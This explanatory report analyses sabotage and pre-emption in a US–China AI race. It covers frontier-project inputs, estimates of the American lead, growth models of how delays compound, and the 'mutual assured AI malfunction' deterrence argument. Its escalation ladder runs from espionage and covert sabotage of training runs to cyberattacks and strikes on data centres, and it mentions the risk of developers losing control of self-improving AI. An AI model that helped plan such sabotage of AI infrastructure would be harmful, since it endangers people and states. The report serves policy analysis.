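# Sabotage and Pre-emptive Disruption in an AI Race

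## What sabotage and pre-emption mean in an AI race

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to be first to build more capable artificial intelligence. In late 2026, American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are ahead. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) are some months behind. Both countries' governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. A competitor can work faster, or it can try to slow a rival by damaging the rival's project or cutting off its supplies.

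### Sabotage, preventive attack and pre-emptive attack

Sabotage is deliberate damage, covert or open, meant to slow or degrade a rival's project. In AI, the target could be a data centre or a training run, which is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model.

"Preventive" and "pre-emptive" describe the attacker's reason for striking now, so an act of sabotage can be either. An attack is preventive when the attacker expects the rival to be stronger later, as when a boy picks a fight with a classmate who is growing fast and would soon beat him. An attack is pre-emptive when the attacker believes the rival's own hostile move is imminent, as when someone in a bar sees a fist go back and punches first. Journalists often use "pre-emptive" for both, which hides a difference in evidence. A pre-emptive attacker needs signs that the rival is about to act, while a preventive attacker needs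 only a forecast that the rival will grow stronger, which is nearly always available. Most of the attacks on AI projects that strategists discuss would be preventive, because the attacker fears what the rival's next model may make possible.

Economists use "pre-emption" in another sense, to mean investing early to deter a rival without damaging anything the rival has. For example, a supermarket chain opens a second branch in a small town before the town needs one, and a competitor that had planned to build there decides it would no longer be profitable. An AI company that launches a product early, or commits to an enormous data centre partly to discourage others, pre-empts only in this economic sense.

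### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on the exact threshold. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

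A government might attack a rival's AI project because of the military power that AI could give the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology founder Alexandr Wang, argues that superintelligence would speed up every later military invention. It distinguishes a superiority that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn it. Its examples of what could create such a monopoly include AI that locates hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile shield good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Other writers speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that no rival, even one with nuclear weapons, could effectively resist. This is the extreme case of a first-mover advantage, a benefit that goes to whoever reaches a capability first and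 that later arrivals cannot easily undo. No country has built any of these weapons, but a government has a motive to attack if it thinks a rival might build them.

### Why a follower or a leader might act

A follower can try to slow the leader. If it believes that the leader is close to a decisive advantage, its chance to act is now, while its own forces still count for something. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They also give a reason that does not depend on the leader's intentions: a developer in a hurry could lose control of its AI, and the harm would reach everyone. (They go on to argue that mutual threats of sabotage could keep the peace, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction.)

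A leader can disable its followers' projects, or block them by refusing to supply what they need. It is tempted to do so because its lead may not last. While it is ahead, it has better tools and perhaps a stronger bargaining position, and if growth compounds, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Blocking is already American policy. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest from a Washington think tank, collects arguments for restricting China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and American models. Such export controls are not sabotage, because they break nothing, but they too are meant to hold back a rival.

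States and companies approach these choices with different fears. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each relies on its own strength, and a rival's rise can look like a threat to survival. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters," Axios reported. A company fears losing customers, investors and staff to whoever overtakes it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing each other towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". A company that wrecks a competitor's servers also faces prosecution and lawsuits, while a state that does so faces retaliation.

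Security and commercial motives mix in practice. Anthropic has tightened its defences against Chinese firms that copy its models, which may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. It justified the step partly on grounds of national security, but protecting its models from cheap imitation also makes commercial sense.

### What a frontier project depends on

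A frontier project is one that tries to build models as capable as the best in existence. Some of its inputs are much more exposed to sabotage than others.

| Input | What it is | Can a rival damage it? | Can a rival steal it? | Can a rival withhold it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Specialised processors for training and running models | Yes, along with the building that holds them | Some, and smugglers get others past export bans | Yes, if it controls the chips or the machines that make them |
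| Data centres | Buildings full of networked chips | Yes, physically or through software | No, though intruders can misuse the computers | Yes, by refusing to rent out computing power |
| Electric power | For the largest sites, as much as a city uses | Yes, including outside the site | Hardly | Seldom, since supply is mostly domestic |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Yes, but developers keep copies | Yes, and a copy works as well as the original | Yes, by keeping them private |
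| Training data | Text, exercises and other models' answers | Yes, by tampering | Yes | In part |
| Skilled people | Researchers and engineers | Yes, through threats or violence | It can hire them away, or recruit them as spies | Yes, through limits on travel and work |

Chips and data centres matter most, because adding computing power has so far been the most reliable way to improve models. They are also where the United States and China differ most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together. Rented computing power is easy to withhold. In November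 2026, after Washington tightened its rules on leasing chips to Chinese customers, Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Replacing rented chips with Chinese-made ones would be slow. By the same outlet's figures, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs about 50 quadrillion when running a model.

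Training data is harder to guard, because a company that sells access to its model also sells the model's answers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an experiment that Hindustan Times describes, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says its new defences have cut this collection by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

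People relocate slowly and by their own choice, so they are an awkward target for either side. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more and more of them stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Next Web (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

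### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

A lead can be measured in months or as a ratio of some quantity, such as the 16-fold advantage in computing power above. Researchers usually estimate a lead in months by finding the leader's earlier model that scored about the same as a follower's model and counting the time between the two releases. The United States is ahead in nearly all of these estimates, by three to about nine months.

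The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the top of the index was American and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI has compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. In May it found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. China makes the strongest open-weight models, so this figure is relevant to the national gap too. But it comes from a different comparison over a much shorter period, so it doesn't show that the Chinese lag has fallen from seven months to four.

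Skill at cyberattack should be measured separately because a saboteur could use it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short hacking and security tasks and on longer simulated attacks against company networks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI puts them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and warns against extending the result to other abilities. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and placed a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

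The choice of test affects how far behind a model appears to be. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to a closed model released 5 months earlier. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran it through a broader set of tests and found it about 8 months behind.

The contrary claim, that America had lost its AI lead, gained attention in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited the model's win over the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on one ranking of front-end coding, i.e. building the visible part of websites and apps. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It never achieved the most serious kind of software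 break-in in 41 attempts, while the leading models averaged 20. The testers called their results preliminary, and they covered only cyber skills, but American models clearly still had a large lead in that important field.

The usual estimates of the American lead may be too low, because they count from public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for this, as a personal estimate. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models arrive in jumps, so matching a follower to the next-better or the next-worse frontier model gives different answers, and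 fitting smooth trend lines is probably the better method. Overall, a lead of about seven months by public release, and perhaps nine in reality, seems reasonable. Tom's Hardware suggested in late November that the visible gap could grow to nine months as chip rental and distillation became harder.

China's position depends partly on having a leader to follow. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the difference in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that China recovers about half of it through distillation. This complicates the follower's case for sabotage, because a developer that learns from the leader's models would lose one of its own sources of progress if it stopped the leader.

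The gaps among American laboratories are shorter, and the order changes. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 150, with overlapping margins of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145. Claude Opus 4.5 only matched what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored three and a half months earlier. By late November 2026, Anthropic had the top public model on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. These rankings cover only released models. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had launched days before, so the true order may differ from the public one.

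## How growth turns a delay or a lead into an advantage

The value of a lead in AI, or of a delay caused by sabotage, depends on how AI capability grows. American developers are roughly seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If capability doubles at a steady pace, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's stays the same. If each advance speeds up the next, the ratio grows. If progress gets harder or followers can copy the leader, it shrinks.

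### Steady doubling

A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time to double whatever its size. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower, because the follower needs L/D more doublings to reach the leader's present level.

A six-month lead gives a larger advantage when capability grows faster. In a hypothetical case where capability doubles every 12 months, six months is half a doubling, so the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every two months, six months is three doublings, and the leader is 8 times as capable. In both cases, the lead in months and the capability ratio stay constant as long as both sides keep growing at the same rate.

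The inputs to real AI models have grown at a pace between those two. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates that the computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these amount to 12- to 15-fold growth a year, or a doubling about every three months. At that pace, a developer with a seven-month lead would have between four and five times its rival's combined inputs.

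That is a ratio of inputs, so it doesn't mean "four times as intelligent". Capability has no natural unit. A model with four times the effective computing power may write only slightly better emails and yet find software flaws that the weaker model never finds.

### What damage costs the victim

Suppose sabotage destroys half of a rival's capacity, and the rival then grows at its old rate. It has to double once to get back to where it was, so it loses one doubling time. More generally, if sabotage destroys a fraction f of capacity and capacity doubles every D months, recovery takes D × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months. Losing three quarters sets the rival back two doubling times, and losing 90% sets it back about 3.3. The same damage causes a shorter delay when growth is faster. Losing half sets the rival back a year if capacity doubles yearly, but only two months if it doubles every two months.

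A fixed delay sets a project back more when growth is faster. Some repairs take a set time however fast the industry is growing, for instance when a site has to wait for a large piece of electrical equipment. If a whole project stands still for 18 months when it would otherwise have doubled every six months, it misses three doublings and ends up at an eighth of the size it would have reached.

| Doubling time (invented) | Value of a six-month lead | Time lost if half the capacity goes | Cost of an 18-month standstill |
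| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 12 months | factor of 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2 times | 6 months | factor of 8 |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 4 months | factor of 23 |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2 months | factor of 512 |

In a fast race, then, how long the repair takes matters more than how much capacity is lost. At any growth rate, a standstill that lasts longer than the leader's lead also puts the follower in front. If the lead is seven months, an 18-month standstill would leave the follower 11 months ahead. But that requires the whole project to stop. A developer that loses one of its ten sites loses a tenth of its capacity, which by the formula above sets it back by about 15% of one doubling time.

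A lasting cut to a rival's growth rate has a small effect at first, but the effect compounds. Suppose a rival's doubling time goes from six months to eight because it can no longer buy the best chips, the kind of effect export controls aim for. Over two years it doubles three times instead of four, so it grows 8-fold instead of 16-fold and ends up half as large as it would have been. After four years it is a quarter as large. Destroying half its capacity in one night would also have left it half as large after two years, but it would still be half as large after four.

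### Growth that feeds on itself

If AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, the doubling time itself could keep getting shorter. Such growth is superexponential. A simple equation for it is

dx/dt = x²

where x is capability and dx/dt is the speed at which capability rises. Under exponential growth, a project ten times as capable improves ten times as fast. Here it improves a hundred times as fast. To solve the equation, divide both sides by x² and integrate, which gives 1/x = 1/x₀ − t, where x₀ is the starting level. Turned upside down, this is x = x₀/(1 − x₀t). The quantity 1/x falls at a steady rate, and as it approaches zero, x shoots up towards infinity.

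In this example, which uses invented numbers, the leader starts at 1, the follower starts at 0.8, and one unit of time is 24 months. The leader then takes 12 months to double for the first time, and the follower takes six months to reach the leader's starting level.

| Months elapsed | t | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Share of the leader's capability that an attacker must destroy to draw level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
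| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 21.6 | 0.9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 71% |
| 23.8 | 0.99 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 | 96% |

The follower is exactly six months behind in every row, but those six months give the leader a growing advantage. No real project reaches infinity, because chips, electricity or good ideas would run short first and the equation would stop applying.

Now suppose that at t = 0.9 sabotage cuts the leader from 10 to 2.5, which puts the follower ahead at 2.9. The larger project grows faster, so the gap widens. About seven months later the follower has reached 20 and the former leader 10, and a month after that they are at 100 and 17. Under exponential growth, the follower's lead would have stayed at 14%. Under superexponential growth, a project may never recover from one successful attack, so both sides have more to gain from attacking and more to fear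 from being second.

The follower also has a reason to act early. At the start it needs to destroy only a fifth of the leader's capability to draw level, while near the end it needs to destroy almost all of it. The same proportional damage also delays the leader longer if it comes early. Cutting the leader's capability by three quarters sets it back six years at the start, but only a little over seven months at t = 0.9. Under exponential growth the follower has no such reason to hurry, because destroying a fifth is enough at any time. An early strike on the follower would gain the leader more time too, but the leader has less need to strike because waiting already works in its favour.

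But the follower has the least evidence that growth is superexponential early on. In the first 12 months of this example, the leader goes from 1 to 2, just as it would if it doubled every year. A government that strikes early, when it is easiest, would be acting on a theory of growth that could be wrong.

### Growth that slows, and followers that copy

Progress may instead get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose two projects each add one unit of capability a month, with the leader at 12 and the follower at 6, so the leader is twice as capable. Two years later they are at 36 and 30, and the leader is only 1.2 times as capable, although its lead is still six months. A follower in this position loses little by waiting, and sabotage that delays the leader by six months matters a little less every year.

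Copying narrows leads too, and it makes sabotage partly self-defeating. Suppose a leader doubles its capability every 12 months and a follower reproduces each advance six months later. On its own, the follower would double its capability only every 24 months. If it stops the leader's work for a year, it spends six months copying the leader's existing advances and six months doing its own research. It ends the year 19% ahead of the leader, but about a sixth below where it would have been had it left the leader alone. That may be worthwhile for a government that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage, but probably not for a company that wants to sell the best product it can. Chinese laboratories that rely on distillation are in something like the follower's position.

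A well-known argument that a modest lead could be decisive also failed because of copying. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo disagreed with the many people who took this to mean that no single project could dominate, because many rivals would always be close behind. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He pointed to new types of warship that could each defeat an entire fleet of the old type. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about four months and three years, and technology projects sometimes have leads that long.

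He used a toy model to explain how one project could get so far ahead without out-inventing everyone else combined. In the model, every project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secret innovations innovates fastest, so its secret stock grows faster than anyone else's. He expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, and noted that the Soviet Union, with spies inside the Manhattan Project, still needed four more years to build a bomb. Even in this gradual scenario, he estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

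Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader and a follower are like two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, which its followers can use too, its lead in ideas grows only slightly and its lead in time shrinks a lot. With invented numbers, 100 secret ideas are a one-year lead when followers find 100 ideas a year, but a lead of about five weeks when they find 1,000.

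The correction is right, but it doesn't settle how dangerous a lead is. In the table of superexponential growth above, the follower never falls more than six months behind but ends up 26 times weaker. When a commenter asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain such an advantage. So the danger of a lead depends a good deal on how much of the leader's progress is its own and how well it can keep that part secret.

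### Whether a lead could become permanent

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described speculative essay, applies the same reasoning to whole economies. Countries have long doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If America's economy is 8 times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it stays 8 times as large. After AGI, Davidson argues, output could pay for more AI and robot labour, which would produce more output, and growth would become superexponential. He models a country's output as Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), which solves dx/dt = x² when k = 1. The growth rate in this model is proportional to output, so the country that starts out largest grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99% of everything. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth nearly this much.

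Davidson considers two objections to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The first is that countries trade, so the unit that matters is the trading bloc. If the United States has 25% of world output, the countries with the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share after developing AGI, and the United States and its allies together already have it. The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might accept this loss, since an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon make it up, or that it could cut its trade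 ties gradually instead.

He finds copying the most convincing objection. He notes that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Factories and workers are mostly outside America, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreigners build new machines abroad, where others could study them. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The essay deliberately leaves out whether rivals would use force to prevent it. But a rival that believed the formula and saw such a bloc forming would have the follower's reasons for striking early.

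Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a contest between two blocs in more detail. He follows the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their computing hardware. These combine, together with other capital, into a gap in income. Each gap is a logarithm, so a constant gap means a constant ratio. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the outcome:

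- change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × use gap
- change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × use gap

A negative λ means a gap closes by itself as followers imitate the leader. At −0.14 a year, for example, half the gap disappears in about five years. A positive λₓ means better AI directly speeds up further improvement, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. The other two numbers connect the gaps. β is how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much a bloc's use of AI increases when its AI improves.

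In this setup, a lead can grow even without an intelligence explosion. If both λs are negative, the gap still widens when β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z, meaning that learning from use is stronger than catching up. In one of Sytsma's examples, where progress stalls, β × ρ is 0.005 and λₓ × λ_z is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. In another, where each bloc learns a great deal from use, β × ρ is 0.81 and λₓ × λ_z is 0.04, so the lead grows. When hardware is scarce, the leader can get a similar effect by spending its extra income on more chips.

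The real values are unknown, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, gave the leader a head start of three to 24 months, and followed each run for 20 years. The gap closed in 20–24% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start mostly widened the gap in runs where it didn't close. When investment could respond quickly, the share of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower rose from 46% with a three-month start to 62% with a 24-month start. Of those runs, 96% involved an intelligence explosion. Runs in which the gap neither closed nor reached a hundredfold also count as divergent, although the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

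Sytsma stresses that these percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. He drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and that choice alone puts an intelligence explosion in more than 60% of his runs. The upper limit combines a published estimate of how much automated research could speed up software with simple assumptions about how much of the speed-up stays with the leader. A reader who doubts those assumptions should expect far fewer hundredfold gaps. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that the strengths of the feedbacks stay constant for 20 years, which rules out a boom that fizzles.

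The experiments on intervention are more informative because they compare cases within the model. Sytsma took runs that were heading for a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. The stronger of his two policy packages permanently slows the leader's research and hardware purchases, so it is more like lasting harm to the growth rate than a single attack. At medium strength, it prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of runs without an intelligence explosion but only 6% of runs with one. At full strength, the figures were 93% and 12%, and starting earlier raised the latter to about 25%. In this model, a follower has time to wait and see unless there is an intelligence explosion, in which case even early and forceful action usually fails.

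### Whether AI progress is speeding itself up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI systems are already speeding up its AI research, but that no system can yet design its successor without help. AI's help with research leads to superexponential growth only if each improvement speeds up the next one by more than the rising difficulty of research slows it down.

Cunningham and eight other economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms become 1% more efficient while its staff and chips stay the same. If new improvements arrive less than 1% faster, growth gradually slows. If they arrive exactly 1% faster, growth is exponential, and if they arrive more than 1% faster, growth accelerates by itself. In the invented example above, where speed depends on x², improvements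 arrive about 2% faster.

To estimate where AI stands, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of three links:

1. How strongly research effort raises algorithmic efficiency. They put this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. How strongly better AI raises research effort. Hardly anyone has measured this.
3. How strongly algorithmic efficiency raises capability. They put this at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

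For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the 15% required.

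The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' self-reports and because research needs more than people's work. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists another estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it in the same calculation lowers the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would then be enough. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

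Other evidence is also mixed. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a 2025 survey, though, experts gave only a 20% chance, and skilled general forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because adding AI agents to a problem brings more waste and repetition.

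Bottlenecks are the main reason to expect any acceleration to be short. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly speeds up the parts of research where results are easy to check, and the other parts then limit progress. Research also needs chips for experiments. Some new algorithms seem to give their full benefit only at larger scale, so if the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithmic progress might eventually stop too.

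A spurt could still matter in a race. If the leader hits a ceiling, a follower on the same path reaches it some months later, and the leader's superiority ends. The leader would have to use those months to gain something lasting, such as a military advantage or control of the chip supply. A rival that expected a spurt would therefore worry most about what the leader might do in that time.

On present evidence, exponential growth seems to describe AI better, though self-sustaining acceleration is a serious possibility in the next few years. The example of a leader cut from 10 to 2.5 is therefore a warning about a possible future rather than a description of 2026. It also overstates the effect of sabotage by treating capability as a single thing that an attacker can destroy. An attack on a data centre destroys chips, but the victim keeps its algorithms and usually copies of its models. If chips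 are the bottleneck, losing them slows the victim's other progress and the attack does lasting harm. If algorithms matter more, the victim can resume from nearly the same level of knowledge once it finds other chips to use.

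## The view that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace

If AI growth reinforces itself, a follower has a strong reason to attack the leader early. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and conclude, fairly hopefully, that no government has much reason to try to dominate the world through AI if every government expects its rivals to wreck any such attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". The idea soon attracted critics, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several, including researchers at RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

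TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article announcing the proposal, asks readers to imagine that China overtakes the American laboratories and is about to build a self-improving superintelligence. The United States would feel threatened whether or not China could control the system, and might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. If the United States got there first, China would have the same reason to threaten American data centres. So would Russia, which has little chance of winning the race but could still stop someone else from winning.

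### The argument in five steps

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether or not the rival can control it.
2. AI projects are easy to spy on and to disable.
3. Protecting them is slow and expensive, and the protection is never complete.
4. A state that bids for dominance through AI should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.
5. States that understand this hold back.

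The first step combines two dangers, loss of control and a decisive strategic advantage. A state would have little reason to trust a rival's promise not to use such an advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM against its critics, that Russia would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to such power is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors. They calculate that if this made research ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A leader that began its recursion seven months before its rival could then do almost six years' worth of research, at the old pace, before the rival started, so a lead of only a few months doesn't reassure them.

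AI research hasn't accelerated nearly that much so far, and perhaps it never will. But the first step only requires governments to take the possibility seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that a state can't base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Requiring only a possibility makes the premise easier to defend, but it also means that a government could sabotage a project that was never going to produce a superintelligence.

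For the second step, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the size of frontier data centres, which cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. They call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" and say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A developer may also fail to notice sabotage, because training runs sometimes give disappointing results for innocent reasons.

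The third step is about hardening data centres against attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one deep enough to survive missiles would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. If an ordinary site takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten. A developer with a seven-month lead would lose that lead if it waited the extra four years or more, so it would have to keep working above ground in the meantime, where its rivals could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise have bought chips. For a superpower in a hurry, the delay would probably matter more than the money. Rivals could also attack the site during construction, and a bunker wouldn't protect against a spy or a blackmailed employee inside.

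The last two steps concern what states expect of each other. In a summary of their strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of intervention could be enough, so the standoff might hold without any attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of ways the world might handle dangerous AI, describes a similar outcome under the name "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries police themselves and avoid provocative projects. But it adds that each side needs to see enough of what the other is doing and have enough ability to disrupt it. If only one side could do this, the other would have no protection against a bid for dominance.

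### The escalation ladder

A state that wants to stop a rival's project can choose between mild and severe methods. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them on an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers secretly degrade the project, so that the finished model is worse than it should have been.
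3. Overt cyberattack: the attacker uses software to disrupt a data centre or its power supply, in a way that the victim can plainly see.
4. Physical strikes: the attacker uses weapons to destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. Wider hostilities: the attacker threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI, which could lead to open war.

The authors compare the second rung to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, because the lower rungs should be enough.

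The ladder also lets a government warn its rival. Starting with a small disruption shows that the government objects and is willing to go further, and it gives the rival a chance to stop. This works only if the rival recognizes the disruption as sabotage. A developer that blames a failed training run on its own engineers hasn't been warned, so covert sabotage may delay a rival but does little to warn it.

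The upper rungs are now more than a theoretical possibility in strategy papers. In September 2026, Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* described a report in which a former national security adviser from the Obama years called for the United States to start preparing drills and to consider striking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI.

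### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after the other has struck first. Neither side attacks, because it wouldn't survive the retaliation. Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project while the rival is still building it, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence by punishment and the second deterrence by denial. A state can punish an attacker only if it knows who attacked it and its own weapons survive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM requires neither, because a government that expects to lose a project has a reason not to start it, even if it would never find out who sabotaged it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

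They describe such sabotage as pre-emptive, although most of it would be preventive. They narrow the difference by arguing that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war. A government that accepts this argument can present sabotage as self-defence.

Besides denial, MAIM keeps punishment in reserve. TIME's article says the United States must make clear that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", and the top rung of the ladder includes threats against things other than AI.

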